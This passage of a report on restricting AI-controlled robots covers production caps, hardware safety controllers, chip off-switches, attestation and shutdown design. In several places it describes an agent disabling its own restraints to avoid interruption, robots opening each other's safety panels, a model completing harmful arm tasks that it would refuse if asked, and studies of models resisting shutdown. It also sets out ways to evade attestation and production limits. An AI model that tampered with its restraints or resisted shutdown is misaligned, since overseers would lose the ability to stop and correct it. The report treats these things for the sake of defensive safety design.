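A robot could interfere with its restraints without any hostile aim. Luo and colleagues note that an AI agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to avoid interruptions. If a sensor stops a robot whenever somebody walks past, the robot will finish more work if it turns the sensor toward the wall. A cleaning robot might also unplug the radio beacon that marks its boundary just to vacuum behind it.

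Designers can put a safety controller where the robot's own arms can't reach, such as high on its back, but a second robot of the same model can still reach it. Two robots could each obey a ban on self-modification while opening each other's panels, so the ban has to cover changes to any robot.

Vermeer and colleagues call for physical security that stops malicious people from sabotaging safety features or adding dangerous equipment. Any locks and seals would also have to resist a robot that may be stronger than a person and can work all night.

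A complete ban on robots repairing robots would be expensive for large fleets. A company could let robots change batteries, grippers and worn joints, but allow only people to service the compartment that contains the safety controller, its power supply and its wiring. This works only while the compartment rarely needs attention, because if technicians have to open it every week, the company will be tempted to let a robot do it.

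An outside tester can find out what a robot's hands can do without waiting for a better AI model. A skilled person would operate the robot remotely and spend a day trying to disable its restraints with household tools and a second robot's help. If that person can't disable the restraints, the robot's current model is unlikely to do so. The tester should repeat the trial whenever the maker improves the hands.

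### The argument that robot factories could multiply

Robots that can repair robots may eventually build them as well. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine where this could lead in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

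The argument starts from a future in which AI-directed machines can do all physical work, including making parts, assembling robots and building factories. Robots could then build more factories, which would produce more robots. The network of factories would copy itself as a whole, without any single robot having to do so. Many of its machines would look nothing like humanoids.

Forethought used two calculations to estimate that the number of robots might then double in about a year, even with today's physical technology. The most recent doubling took six years.

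Forethought gives more weight to a calculation that compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, the value added by American manufacturing was about half the value of its physical capital. If all of that output became new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. AI could make the factories more productive, which Forethought thinks would shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

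The other calculation asks how soon a humanoid could pay for itself:

- An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
- A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively as an average worker, might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year.
- At a cost of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in about five months.

Building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, so the estimate rises to one or two years. It falls back to about a year because AI would replace the human planning and design work that now adds to a robot's cost.

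Both calculations assume that AI can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies, and that such AI is cheap and plentiful. Robots in 2026 still fail at handling unfamiliar objects, so the argument is about a possible future rather than what current machines will do. The estimate of "about a year" is also uncertain, since one passage in the paper's appendix gives "a few years" instead.

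Money is also an imperfect measure of how fast factories can reproduce. American manufacturers' output includes goods such as bread, medicines and furniture, which can't be used to build more factories. Converting factories to make machine tools and robots would take time, most of which the calculation leaves out.

The slowest part of the supply chain could matter more than the speed of robot assembly. If a chip factory takes three years to build, assembling robots faster won't keep their number doubling every year once the existing chip supply runs out. Forethought accepts that one type of equipment that lags behind the rest could slow overall growth. It expects energy, more than raw materials, to eventually limit the number of robots.

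Growth could also be faster than the estimate. Forethought expects robots to become cheaper to make as production grows, and suggests that the growth rate might double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. It thinks doublings could eventually take days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. The analogy is weak support for a rule about robots made from steel and microchips, whose parts come from many separate industries.

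Humanoid shipments have more than doubled each year since 2024, which is faster than the argument requires. But these robots came from ordinary factories with human staff, and the growth started from a very small number. A better sign that robots were taking over their own production would be a steep fall in the human labour needed to make each one, counted across the whole supply chain.

### What a production cap would change

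Suppose there are 100,000 general-purpose robots and their number doubles every year for ten years:

100,000 × 2¹⁰ = 102.4 million

A cap of 200,000 new robots a year gives a very different total, even if manufacturers use the full allowance every year:

100,000 + (10 × 200,000) = 2.1 million

Neither calculation accounts for robots that wear out. The cap has no effect at first, because a population of 100,000 that doubles every year adds only 100,000 robots in the first year and 200,000 in the second. If the population doubles more slowly, the cap takes effect even later. In the table, production follows the doubling rate until it reaches the cap, which is why the total for annual doubling is slightly below 2.1 million.

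| Doubling time | Robots after ten years, no cap | First year in which the cap reduces production | Robots after ten years, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 102.4 million | 3 | 2.0 million |
| Two years | 3.2 million | 6 | 1.6 million |
| Three years | 1.0 million | 10 | 1.0 million |

The case for a cap therefore depends on the doubling time, which is the least certain number in the argument. If doubling takes three years, the cap makes almost no difference within a decade. If it takes one year, the cap prevents about 98% of the growth, but legislators would have to adopt it while it still looked unnecessary.

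A cap also needs a definition of what it counts. If it covers only humanoids, a manufacturer could get around it by building wheeled machines with arms, or factories full of specialised equipment.

### Ways to limit production

A law could require people to carry out certain production steps, such as installing the safety controller and switching each robot on for the first time. This would slow growth less than one might expect. If the work takes 30 minutes per robot, one person can finish about 4,000 robots in a working year of 2,000 hours. In the tenth year of annual doubling, 51.2 million new robots would need only 12,800 people. The requirement would be more useful for ensuring that people are present, can see how many robots the factory is making, and can refuse to continue.

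Licensing a key component could set a firmer limit. Regulators would choose a part that every robot needs and that few companies can make, and its makers would sell only to licensed robot factories. Advanced processors may fit that description better than motors, which come from many suppliers. Manufacturers could still get round the limit by stockpiling, by redesigning the robot to use an ordinary chip, or by buying processors officially meant for other products. The restriction also works only while the robot factories can't make the component themselves. (Export licences are a separate matter of trade law.)

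Serial-number accounting would let inspectors compare the parts a manufacturer buys with the robots it sells. Suppose a factory buys 10,000 numbered safety controllers, ships 9,200 robots, scraps 100 controllers and has 500 in its warehouse. Inspectors would have to ask about the missing 200. Accounting can reveal a diversion but can't prevent one, and it will not detect a factory that makes its own controllers and never registers them. It would be more effective if only registered robots could receive cloud services and software updates.

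Vermeer and colleagues would consider banning operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials entirely without people, if the economic or social benefits can't justify the extreme risks. Like their other examples, this is a suggestion, not a law.

Their ban covers what the machines produce, so it would not limit the number of robots. It could stop a hijacked or faulty system from making a toxic chemical and sending it out before anybody noticed. Alt and colleagues raise the similar possibility that an automated laboratory could synthesise and release a hazardous compound, by accident or on command.

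Because the ban covers only "completely autonomous end-to-end" operations, a company could get round it by hiring one person to press a button when a lorry leaves and claiming that the operation was no longer fully autonomous. Vermeer and colleagues separately recommend human monitoring at the crucial points of hazardous operations, and a workable ban would name those points. For a chemical plant, they might be the choice of product, the release of each batch and the delivery address. An inspector could then order a harmless test batch and check whether it left the site without the required approvals.

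### Factories where robots already help build robots

Industrial robots have helped make industrial robots for decades. FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, uses its own robots in the factories that produce new ones. Figure, an American humanoid maker, announced in 2025 that it planned to use its humanoids on its own production line. People still design the robots, decide how many to make and maintain the equipment, and parts come from outside suppliers.

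A ban on robots building robots would outlaw a long-standing factory practice without an obvious gain in safety. The other limits would affect these factories much less. Their staff could carry out a required inspection, and manufacturers already have reasons to number their products. Licensing a component would add paperwork and could cause shortages. The ban on autonomous production of hazardous materials would rarely apply, except perhaps to work with batteries or industrial chemicals.

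A more workable rule would set the limit at the point where robots can expand production without people. Forethought's argument depends on building new factories, since existing ones can produce only so many robots. The rule could therefore let robots work on any production line but require human authorisation for every new robot factory and every large increase in output. It could also require at least one essential component to come from a separately owned and licensed supplier, so that no single network of machines could make more robots on its own.

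Authorising factories would take far fewer decisions than authorising each robot. If each factory made 100,000 robots a year, the 51.2 million built in the tenth year of annual doubling would need 512 factories, few enough for officials to examine each application properly. A factory also currently takes one to two years to build, and inspectors can check its use of land and electricity against the permit.

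The rule would be weakest against many small workshops and against factories in countries that did not adopt it. Forethought expects rival states to compete for the military technologies that robot labour would make possible, which would give each government a reason to approve its own factories quickly. A national limit could then move production abroad without reducing the number of robots in the world.

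## Limits enforced by hardware

A production cap applies to factories, but most of the other restrictions have to work inside the robot, even when a hijacker or a misaligned model controls its main computer. Hardware-enforced limits can do this because the main computer's software can't override them. Some are ordinary engineering, such as the circuits that cut torque in industrial robots and the checks that stop many phones from starting altered software. But off-switches inside AI chips exist only as a design.

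### From instructions to weak motors

An instruction to the model is the easiest limit to override. Training the model to behave safely is more dependable, but the model still makes the decision. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes robot models that the company designed to stop work when a person enters their area, but warns that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

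Ordinary software checks are somewhat harder to bypass. A program between the model and the motors can reject a command that is too fast, regardless of why the model sent it. But like a geofence monitor, the program gives no protection against a hijacker if it runs on the same computer as the model.

A separate safety controller has its own processor and its own wiring to the sensors and motors. A hijacker on the main computer can send it false messages but can't rewrite its program, as long as the designers gave the main computer no way to update it. Agility Robotics is an American company whose humanoid Digit works in factories and warehouses. Its *Built for the Real World* explains that Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall over when it lost communication with that controller. Digit now carries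 a controller on board, which can step in when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Every Digit at a customer's site still works behind barriers.

Circuits in the motor drives are even harder to override. An electric motor turns only while its drive switches current through the windings in the right sequence. A function called Safe Torque Off blocks the switching signals, so the motor produces no torque no matter what the main computer commands. The safety controller triggers the function by dropping the voltage on a wire. Most designs use two wires so that one fault can't disable the function. A cut cable also drops the voltage, which triggers the function too.

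Cutting torque is a suitable way to stop an arm that is bolted to the floor and has brakes on its joints, but a humanoid needs torque to stay upright. Synapticon's *Innovation Submission* argues that humanoids can't safely be powered down at all, although Synapticon is promoting its own replacement for Safe Torque Off. Digit's emergency stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Something therefore has to keep controlling the robot's balance until the stop is complete.

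Physical limits, such as weak motors and small batteries, apply whatever software controls the robot. A robot whose battery lasts 30 minutes at a walking pace of 1.5 m/s can get at most 2.7 km from its charger, unless it recharges elsewhere. Changing either limit requires altering the robot's body, which a robot with good hands might be able to do itself.

Developers can combine these methods. Google DeepMind (2026) recommends using its on-board action model with a reasoning model to judge whether a task is safe, conventional controllers for balance, force and collisions, and safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. The company evaluated the action model mainly on standing robots with two arms, so its assessment does not cover the risks of walking robots.

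### A simple controller behind a complex one

Nobody can yet prove that a large AI model will always control a robot safely, but engineers can prove much more about a small program that only stops the robot. The Simplex architecture combines the model and the program. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on dangerous machines and updating control software while a machine was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

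Suppose a robot is carrying a tray towards a person. When its AI model proposes the next movement, a monitor calculates where the robot would end up and whether a simple controller could still stop it in time. If so, the monitor allows the movement; otherwise, the simple controller takes over and brakes. The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still stop the robot, so it sometimes interrupts a movement that would have been harmless.

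Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend this design for machines run by large AI models. They say it separates capability from authority, because the model can propose anything but moves the machine only while the monitor allows it. The monitor can block or modify a single action, and hand over control only for more serious problems.

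The design depends on a safe action to fall back on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground with one fixed manoeuvre, a roll and a pull upwards. A humanoid helping a patient down a staircase has no equivalent safe action, because the patient may fall if it freezes and almost certainly will if it lets go.

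*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a way to use a fallback controller that has not been proven safe. The fallback proposes a short sequence of moves, and the monitor checks that sequence before letting the main controller act. A faulty fallback may make the robot stop more often, but its unsafe plans should not pass the check. However, the monitor must predict the robot's movements accurately, which is difficult when the robot is touching a person or an unfamiliar object.

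Zheng and colleagues also point out that a monitor can detect only violations that show up in the information it receives. If the camera software misses a child, the monitor may approve a movement that is safe in an empty room.

Even a well-isolated safety controller can depend on the AI software's output. Nvidia sells a robot computer, IGX Thor, with a "safety island" that has its own power, clock and connections and is physically isolated from the main AI processor. In one of the company's example designs, AI software tracks workers through cameras on the walls of a loading bay. When it detects nobody, the safety island temporarily switches off a forklift's own safety system so that the forklift can work faster inside a trailer. Another program watches for blocked cameras and unusual conditions, and restores the forklift's protection if it finds any.

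### What hardware can measure

A safety controller can read speed and joint position from sensors on the motors, force from a sensor in the wrist or from the motor current, and energy from the battery. With a protected clock, it can also measure the time since the last authorisation. Engineers can set a limit for each measurement and test whether the robot stays within it.

No sensor measures intent or deception, and it is also hard to establish whether a substance is dangerous. A gas detector can react to chlorine only after a robot has mixed bleach with descaler, and a tag reader can identify a bottle but not what somebody has since poured into it.

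A robot can do harm while staying within physical limits on its movement. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost robot arm. Grover gave it three harmful instructions, five times each: put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter, and unlabelled vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl. The software between the model and the arm limited only movements that were too fast or out of bounds. The model attempted the harmful task all 15 times and completed it four times. The other attempts failed because the arm handled the objects badly. Those limits were in software, but a certified safety controller with the same thresholds would also have allowed the arm to put the knife in the basket.

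Grover then showed the model pictures from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives, so asking first might have prevented the harm. Grover tested the question only on recorded pictures, with one model and one arm, so the result doesn't show how well asking would work on a moving robot.

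Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that no single mechanism can prevent both collisions and actions that are dangerous only in context. A physical filter can't detect when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a system that reasons about the situation reacts too slowly to prevent a collision. They propose separate gates for plans and movements, both outside the robot's main model.

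The same division applies to the restrictions in the earlier sections.

| Restriction | What hardware can enforce | What still needs software or human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Where a robot may go | A stop at a boundary, using a separate position sensor. A small battery limits range | Whether the position signal is genuine |
| Human approval | No motor power until a signed approval arrives, and none after it expires | Which actions need approval, and whether the movement matches the request |
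| Payments | A signing key that stays on the owner's phone | Whether the goods are dangerous in combination |
| Connections and updates | No radio, a one-way cable, or a chip that checks signatures | Whether a signed update or an approved website is harmful |
| Self-modification | Refusal to start unsigned software, and a sealed compartment for safety parts | Whether a new skill is safe, and what the robot's saved notes may lead it to do |
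| Control of manufacturing | A licensed component that won't start until somebody activates it | What a factory's products are for |
| Shutdown | A circuit that removes torque | Whether stopping now would hurt somebody |
| Tamper-evident logs | Protected storage | Whether the sensors recorded what happened |

Hardware limits help least with payments and manufacturing, because the harm usually happens away from the robot. They help most with shutdown, although someone still has to decide how the robot should stop.

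### Secure boot, attestation and expiring licences

Secure boot prevents a computer from starting software that its maker hasn't signed. The chip begins with a short program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks the signature on the next one before running it, and each later program does the same. On a robot, these checks have to include the AI model's weights. If they end at the operating system, an attacker can install a model with no safety training and every check will still pass.

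Secure boot checks software only as it loads, so it can miss an attacker who exploits a flaw in signed software while the robot is running.

Attestation lets an outsider find out what software a robot is running. A protected chip records a cryptographic fingerprint of each program as it loads. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The inspector then compares the fingerprints with an approved list.

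A dishonest owner could still forward the inspector's question to an unmodified robot and return that robot's answer. One defence is to make the motor drives accept commands only from the computer that signed the answer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a prototype called TALOS that keeps checking for signs of tampering, such as injected code, after a program has started. Gomes adds that most current protected-computing systems cover a computer's main processor, whereas large AI models usually run on graphics processors.

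An operating licence is a permission that expires, like the one that could back up a remote stop signal. The hardware verifies it with a stored public key, so the check works offline. Gomes, who writes about AI chips, suggests renewing licences when a connection is available or by physical delivery. An expired licence could slow the chip instead of switching it off. A robot whose licence has expired might only be able to walk slowly back to its charger.

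The hardware also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back, or one licence could last for ever. A counter of operating hours that can only go up would prevent this too, but a stolen robot could then still have a valid licence after a year in storage.

New rules would not add these features to older machines, and Gomes expects AI chips without them to remain in use for years. The problem could shrink faster for humanoids. If the number of humanoids doubles every year and all new ones comply, the older robots will make up an eighth of the total after three years.

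### Off-switches inside AI chips

A licence check in one place gives an attacker one target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right.

A block on the chip generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser returns a licence signed for that number. If the signature is valid, the block increases its usage allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.

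To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The paper analyses attacks on the design but reports no tests on a finished chip.

Petrie designed the blocks for data-centre accelerators, mainly to prevent a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more of them. Such a project would gain very little from unlocking one chip, but one unlocked robot could injure somebody, so a version for robots would have to meet a stricter standard.

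Chip makers would first have to add the blocks to the smaller processors that robots use. On a hypothetical processor with 10 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 4% of the transistors, and 1,000 would use 0.4%. The blocks should control only the part of the processor that runs the AI model. A data-centre chip can halt mid-calculation, but a robot still has to keep its balance, so its motion and safety controllers must keep working. These controllers would also need a warning before the allowance ran out.

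A robot that shut down because its battery ran out would need a new licence before its model could run again. The charging station could supply one, since Petrie estimates that the blocks' random numbers take up only about 10 kilobytes per chip. An attacker might also bypass the locked chip by connecting another computer to the motors, which is another reason for motor drives to check where their commands come from.

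As with a remote stop signal, the authoriser's keys would become valuable targets. An attacker could steal them, or destroy every copy and so permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches, and requiring signatures from several independent parties. Even with those precautions, a hospital might reasonably hesitate to buy robots that depend on a distant organisation's continued approval.

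### How engineers assess a limit

A failure analysis starts with a list of parts. For each part, engineers ask how it could fail, what the robot would then do, and whether anything would detect the fault. For example, a relay that cuts motor power might weld shut. A common remedy is to put a second relay in series and test both whenever the robot starts, to catch one welded relay before the other fails.

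Fault injection checks the analysis on a real robot. Testers freeze the main computer, unplug a sensor, lower the supply voltage or change values in the safety controller's memory. They record whether the limit still holds and how quickly the robot reacts. These tests cover only the faults that the testers thought to inject.

Inspectors can look for tampering by examining the seals and wiring and comparing firmware fingerprints with the maker's. For chips, Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample. If 1% of a large batch had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. It would probably miss a single altered chip meant for one particular robot, and taking the sampled chips apart destroys them.

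An inspector also needs to confirm that safety protections are independent of each other. The assessment criteria in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) include separate safety mechanisms, possibly with different kinds of sensor, and overrides that only authorised operators can use. A tester could disable one mechanism at a time and see whether the others still stop the robot.

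Functional-safety standards put numbers on reliability. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously, each level sets a range for the hourly rate of dangerous failures, meaning faults that leave the function unable to protect people. SIL 2 covers rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ an hour. For 100,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, the calculation is:

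100,000 × 4,000 hours = 400 million hours a year

400 million × 10⁻⁷ = 40 failures a year

400 million × 10⁻⁶ = 400 failures a year

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 400 to 4,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 40 to 400 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 4 to 40 |

These are failures of a single safety function, and most need not injure anyone. If a robot's stop circuit fails overnight and the morning test finds the fault, nobody gets hurt. But a robot with several safety functions has more that can fail.

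A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole system from the sensor to the motor. Nvidia describes its safety island as capable of SIL 3, but a robot that combines it with a less reliable sensor may not reach that level. Nvidia's laboratory inspects how customers have built its parts into their products, and an outside certification company then decides whether to issue the final certificate.

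The hourly rates cover random hardware faults, such as a worn contact. For design errors, the standards set requirements for how engineers develop, review and test a system. A product brief from Nvidia (2026), for instance, bases part of its SIL 3 claim on the process the company used to develop the chip.

Neither the rates nor these requirements measure resistance to an intelligent attacker. Random faults would be scattered across the fleet and over the year, while an attacker who found a shared flaw could use it on all 100,000 robots in one afternoon. The attacker could also choose a moment when people needed the protection. A maker would have to test this resistance separately, by paying skilled people to attack the safety controller.

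### Leaving a capability out

The principle of least functionality, which Vermeer and colleagues borrow from cybersecurity, is appealing because a capability that a robot doesn't have needs no restraint. Besides limiting the on-board computer, they would leave out unnecessary sensors, reduce the number of joints, and give no hands to a robot that doesn't have to handle anything. Regulators would need standards and tests to judge a builder's reasons for adding any of these parts.

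Hardware limits make robots less useful. A home robot with a grip too weak to hurt anyone probably can't open a jar, and certainly can't lift someone who has fallen. Vermeer and colleagues find that almost all restrictions, and possibly all, have an economic cost, and they favour pushing designs towards specialised machines. Taken far enough, this approach would mean not building general-purpose robots at all.

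Interchangeable parts might make strength limits less restrictive. A household could keep weak hands on its robot and hire a stronger pair for a day's gardening. An inspector can see which hands a robot has, but can't see a software force limit from outside. Some harm, though, takes very little strength or skill. Grover's low-cost arm never got the knife into the toy basket, but it put vitamin tablets in the children's bowl in three of five attempts.

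## Shutting a robot down, and testing that it works

Weak hands and a small battery limit the harm a robot can do, but people still need a way to stop it. People can stop most machines by cutting their power, but a general-purpose robot often has to do something else first, such as put down a load. Its shutdown therefore needs more design and testing than an ordinary off switch.

### Why cutting the power can make things worse

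A two-legged robot that loses power falls over. t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*, a German version of an MIT Technology Review report, describes the warehouse humanoid Digit collapsing face-first onto a concrete floor at a trade fair and dropping what it was carrying. The article treats the fall as a malfunction, but a sudden power cut would have much the same effect. According to the article, such a robot is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 65 kilograms, so a fall releases roughly as much energy as dropping the same weight from waist height.

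Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that cutting the power to a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Its author sells safety equipment, but the physics is not in dispute. If a robot loses power while lifting a person, both fall, and a drone that loses power in flight falls too.

Wheeled robots are much easier to shut down safely than humanoids. According to MiR's *Safety functions overview*, a wheeled transport robot that goes too fast loses power at once, and springs, which need no electricity, push its brakes on. Brakes on a humanoid's joints would help less, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride can still tip over.

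### The standard stop categories

Engineers sort stops into three categories, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines with reference to the standards IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850.

| Category | What happens | Where it works well | Difficulty for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system removes power immediately | Arms and wheeled robots with brakes | The robot falls |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a stop, then the system removes power | Robots that can sit or kneel | Balance control has to keep working until the end |
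| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a stop and keep their power | Robots that are holding something up | A fault or a hijacker can set the robot moving again |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, according to Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives. This is a problem for a robot supporting a patient, because only category 2 keeps holding the patient up. A designer could begin with a category 2 stage, in which the robot stands still until a nurse takes the patient's weight. The robot would then sit down and lose power, as in category 1.

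A category 1 stop also has a weakness, because it relies on the motion controller, which may be the faulty part. The usual remedy is a deadline, after which the safety controller cuts the power whatever the robot is doing. If a robot needs four seconds to kneel, a three-second deadline would topple it every time, while a 20-second deadline would give a hijacker 20 more seconds of movement. Six seconds might be reasonable, though the designer would have to accept that a robot whose motion controller had failed would fall.

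### From the button to a safe state

A safe state is the condition a robot should reach after a stop. Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, announced a category 1 stop for the robot in 2025, together with a stop button on its body and another on a wireless hand-held controller. A stop would go roughly as follows:

1. A worker presses one of the buttons. Losing communication with the robot has the same effect, according to Agility Robotics.
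2. The safety controller on board begins the stop.
3. The motors stay on while Digit slows down and comes to rest on its feet.
4. Digit gets some time to reach a safe state. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, suggests in t3n that it might put down its load and lower itself onto its hands and knees.
5. The safety controller cuts the power.
6. A person resets the stop. Kollmorgen notes that a reset must not restart the machine, so starting work again takes a separate command.

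Not every approach by a person needs the whole sequence. Velagapudi says that Digit could slow down gently when somebody comes too close.

Step 4 is the hardest to get right. On a staircase there is nowhere to kneel, and a robot holding a box above its head may have nowhere to put it down. So the maker has to list several safe states in advance and decide when each applies. The robot might sit with its hands empty in an aisle, but stand still and hold on if it is on a staircase, until somebody comes to help.

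### RAND's order of priorities

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suggest that a malfunctioning robot should above all avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe area to wait for repair. Their examples of safe areas are a corner of a room, the side of a road and a landing area.

A ground robot that wanders into a crowded square could stop and wait for a clear path, but a drone can't stay in the air for long. It needs somewhere to land or, failing that, somewhere to crash without killing anyone or destroying something vital.

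The ranking is sensible for a robot that can still locate itself. But a robot with a broken camera may not be able to tell a corner from a doorway, and the farther it walks in search of a safe area, the more likely it is to hit somebody. A hijacked robot can't be trusted to follow the ranking. Ground robots should probably stop and sit down on the spot by default, and walk to a safer place only when the safety controller can confirm that the sensors and motion controller are working.

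### Who may stop a robot

The table suggests a workable division of powers for general-purpose robots.

| Stop | Who may trigger it | How to limit abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Local button | Anyone who can reach it | It affects one robot, and only an authorised person can restart it |
| Remote stop | The owner and trained operators on duty | Signed orders, with a record of who sent each |
| Fleet-wide stop | The maker and a public authority, acting together | Two signatures, separate keys for each region, and a stop that lets each robot sit down first |
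| Automatic stop | Nobody: the robot stops when it loses contact | A safe posture before the power goes off, so that jamming causes delays but no falls |

A local button should need no password, because the person who needs it may be a visitor or a child. This also means a prankster can stop a delivery robot. Anyone who uses a button on the robot's body has to come within reach of its arms, so a second button elsewhere is worth having. Some makers may not provide any button. Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*, a reposted trade article, quotes a complaint that Tesla's Optimus and many other humanoids have no easy stop, which the speaker says breaks the safety standard.

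Spot, a robot dog from Boston Dynamics, has an automatic stop. The company's *E-Stop Service* describes one or more outside devices that must keep sending Spot messages to confirm contact. If a device misses its deadline or withdraws permission, Spot turns its motors off, according to the company's *Robot Services*. Boston Dynamics warns that cutting motor power abruptly makes Spot drop, and recommends a setting that first tries to stop the robot and sit it down.

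A robot that walks at 1.5 m/s and has a three-second deadline covers 4.5 metres before it reacts to a lost connection. A much shorter deadline reduces that distance but makes the robot sit down whenever the Wi-Fi briefly drops.

DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* explains that Spot's owner can also require several devices to stay in contact at once, such as a remote-operations program and a computer mounted on the robot. Each device can stop Spot but also adds a connection that can fail.

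The owner can configure these software features. Since version 3.3 of Spot's software, the robot can operate without this stop service. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes newer policies with timeouts that set what Spot does after losing contact. An inspector therefore needs to check the settings on the robot in use as well as the features in the manual.

The receive-only stop channel described earlier can't send back confirmation that a fleet-wide stop worked. Vermeer and colleagues suggest requiring robots to carry a beacon that announces their location and status to people and machines nearby. A light on the chest could signal whether a robot has stopped. The safety controller would have to control the light, or a hijacker could make it show "stopped" while the robot kept walking.

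### Keeping the stop away from the model

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) and *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (Palisade Research) report that some AI models interfere with their own shutdown, both in software tests and while controlling a physical robot dog. Instructing the models to allow shutdown did not always prevent this.

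The cause is in dispute. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the behaviour in earlier software tests to ambiguous instructions, not self-preservation. Whatever the cause, the stop has to sit on the safety controller, with its own wiring, where the model can't edit the software or reach the parts. Once the stop begins, the motion controller should ignore the model until a person restarts the robot.

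### Standards for robots that have to balance

The IEEE, an engineers' organisation, set up a study group on humanoids because older standards did not fit them. According to t3n's German version, the group's chair, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, told MIT Technology Review that pressing the red button "doesn't really work" for a humanoid. Prather adds in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook dynamic stability, emotional influence and use by untrained people.

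The group produced a plan for future standards, not a standard. The Robot Report lists its three areas:

- **Classification:** a way to sort robots by what they can do and where they work, so that makers know which standards apply. The group even suggests dropping the word "humanoid", according to t3n.
- **Stability:** numerical measures of balance, methods for testing it, and requirements for how a robot behaves when it falls.
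- **Human-robot interaction:** guidelines for shared tasks and for behaviour that people can interpret. T3n mentions standard lights and sounds, and an appearance that matches the robot's abilities.

Prather warns that people overestimate robots that look human and sometimes become careless around them. During a shutdown, someone may stand too close to a humanoid because they assume it will catch itself if it falls, as a person would.

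The main project under way is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under review and still had to pass later votes before publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

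The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover homes, drones, robots that an operator steers continuously, or loads such as acids and molten metal. A balancing robot that diluted acid in a laboratory, as in the earlier approval example, would therefore be only partly covered. A separate part, still to come, will cover how companies should install these robots in a particular workplace.

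Home robots come under ISO 13482. Its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It will replace the 2014 edition and takes account of physical contact between robots and people.

### How strict the rules should be

Federico Vicentini leads product safety at Boston Dynamics and heads the ISO group writing the standard for balancing robots. He wants the standard to set the goal and leave the method to the designer, according to t3n. A robot could then kneel, sit or lean against a wall, as long as it ended up safe. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes a related objection to strict separation, that a robot forbidden to touch anything can hardly do work that requires contact.

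Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the rules for home robots are too weak. He says the proposed revision of ISO 13482 has no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms suited to the complexities of people and robots working together, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). The speaker in the Kowatek article says that many humanoid companies have no interest in the existing stop requirement.

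Vicentini's approach and Lee's are easier to combine than they look. A standard can let the designer choose how a robot stops and still set numerical limits on how far it may travel and how hard it may hit somebody while stopping. Without those limits, two laboratories could test the same robot and disagree on whether it passes.

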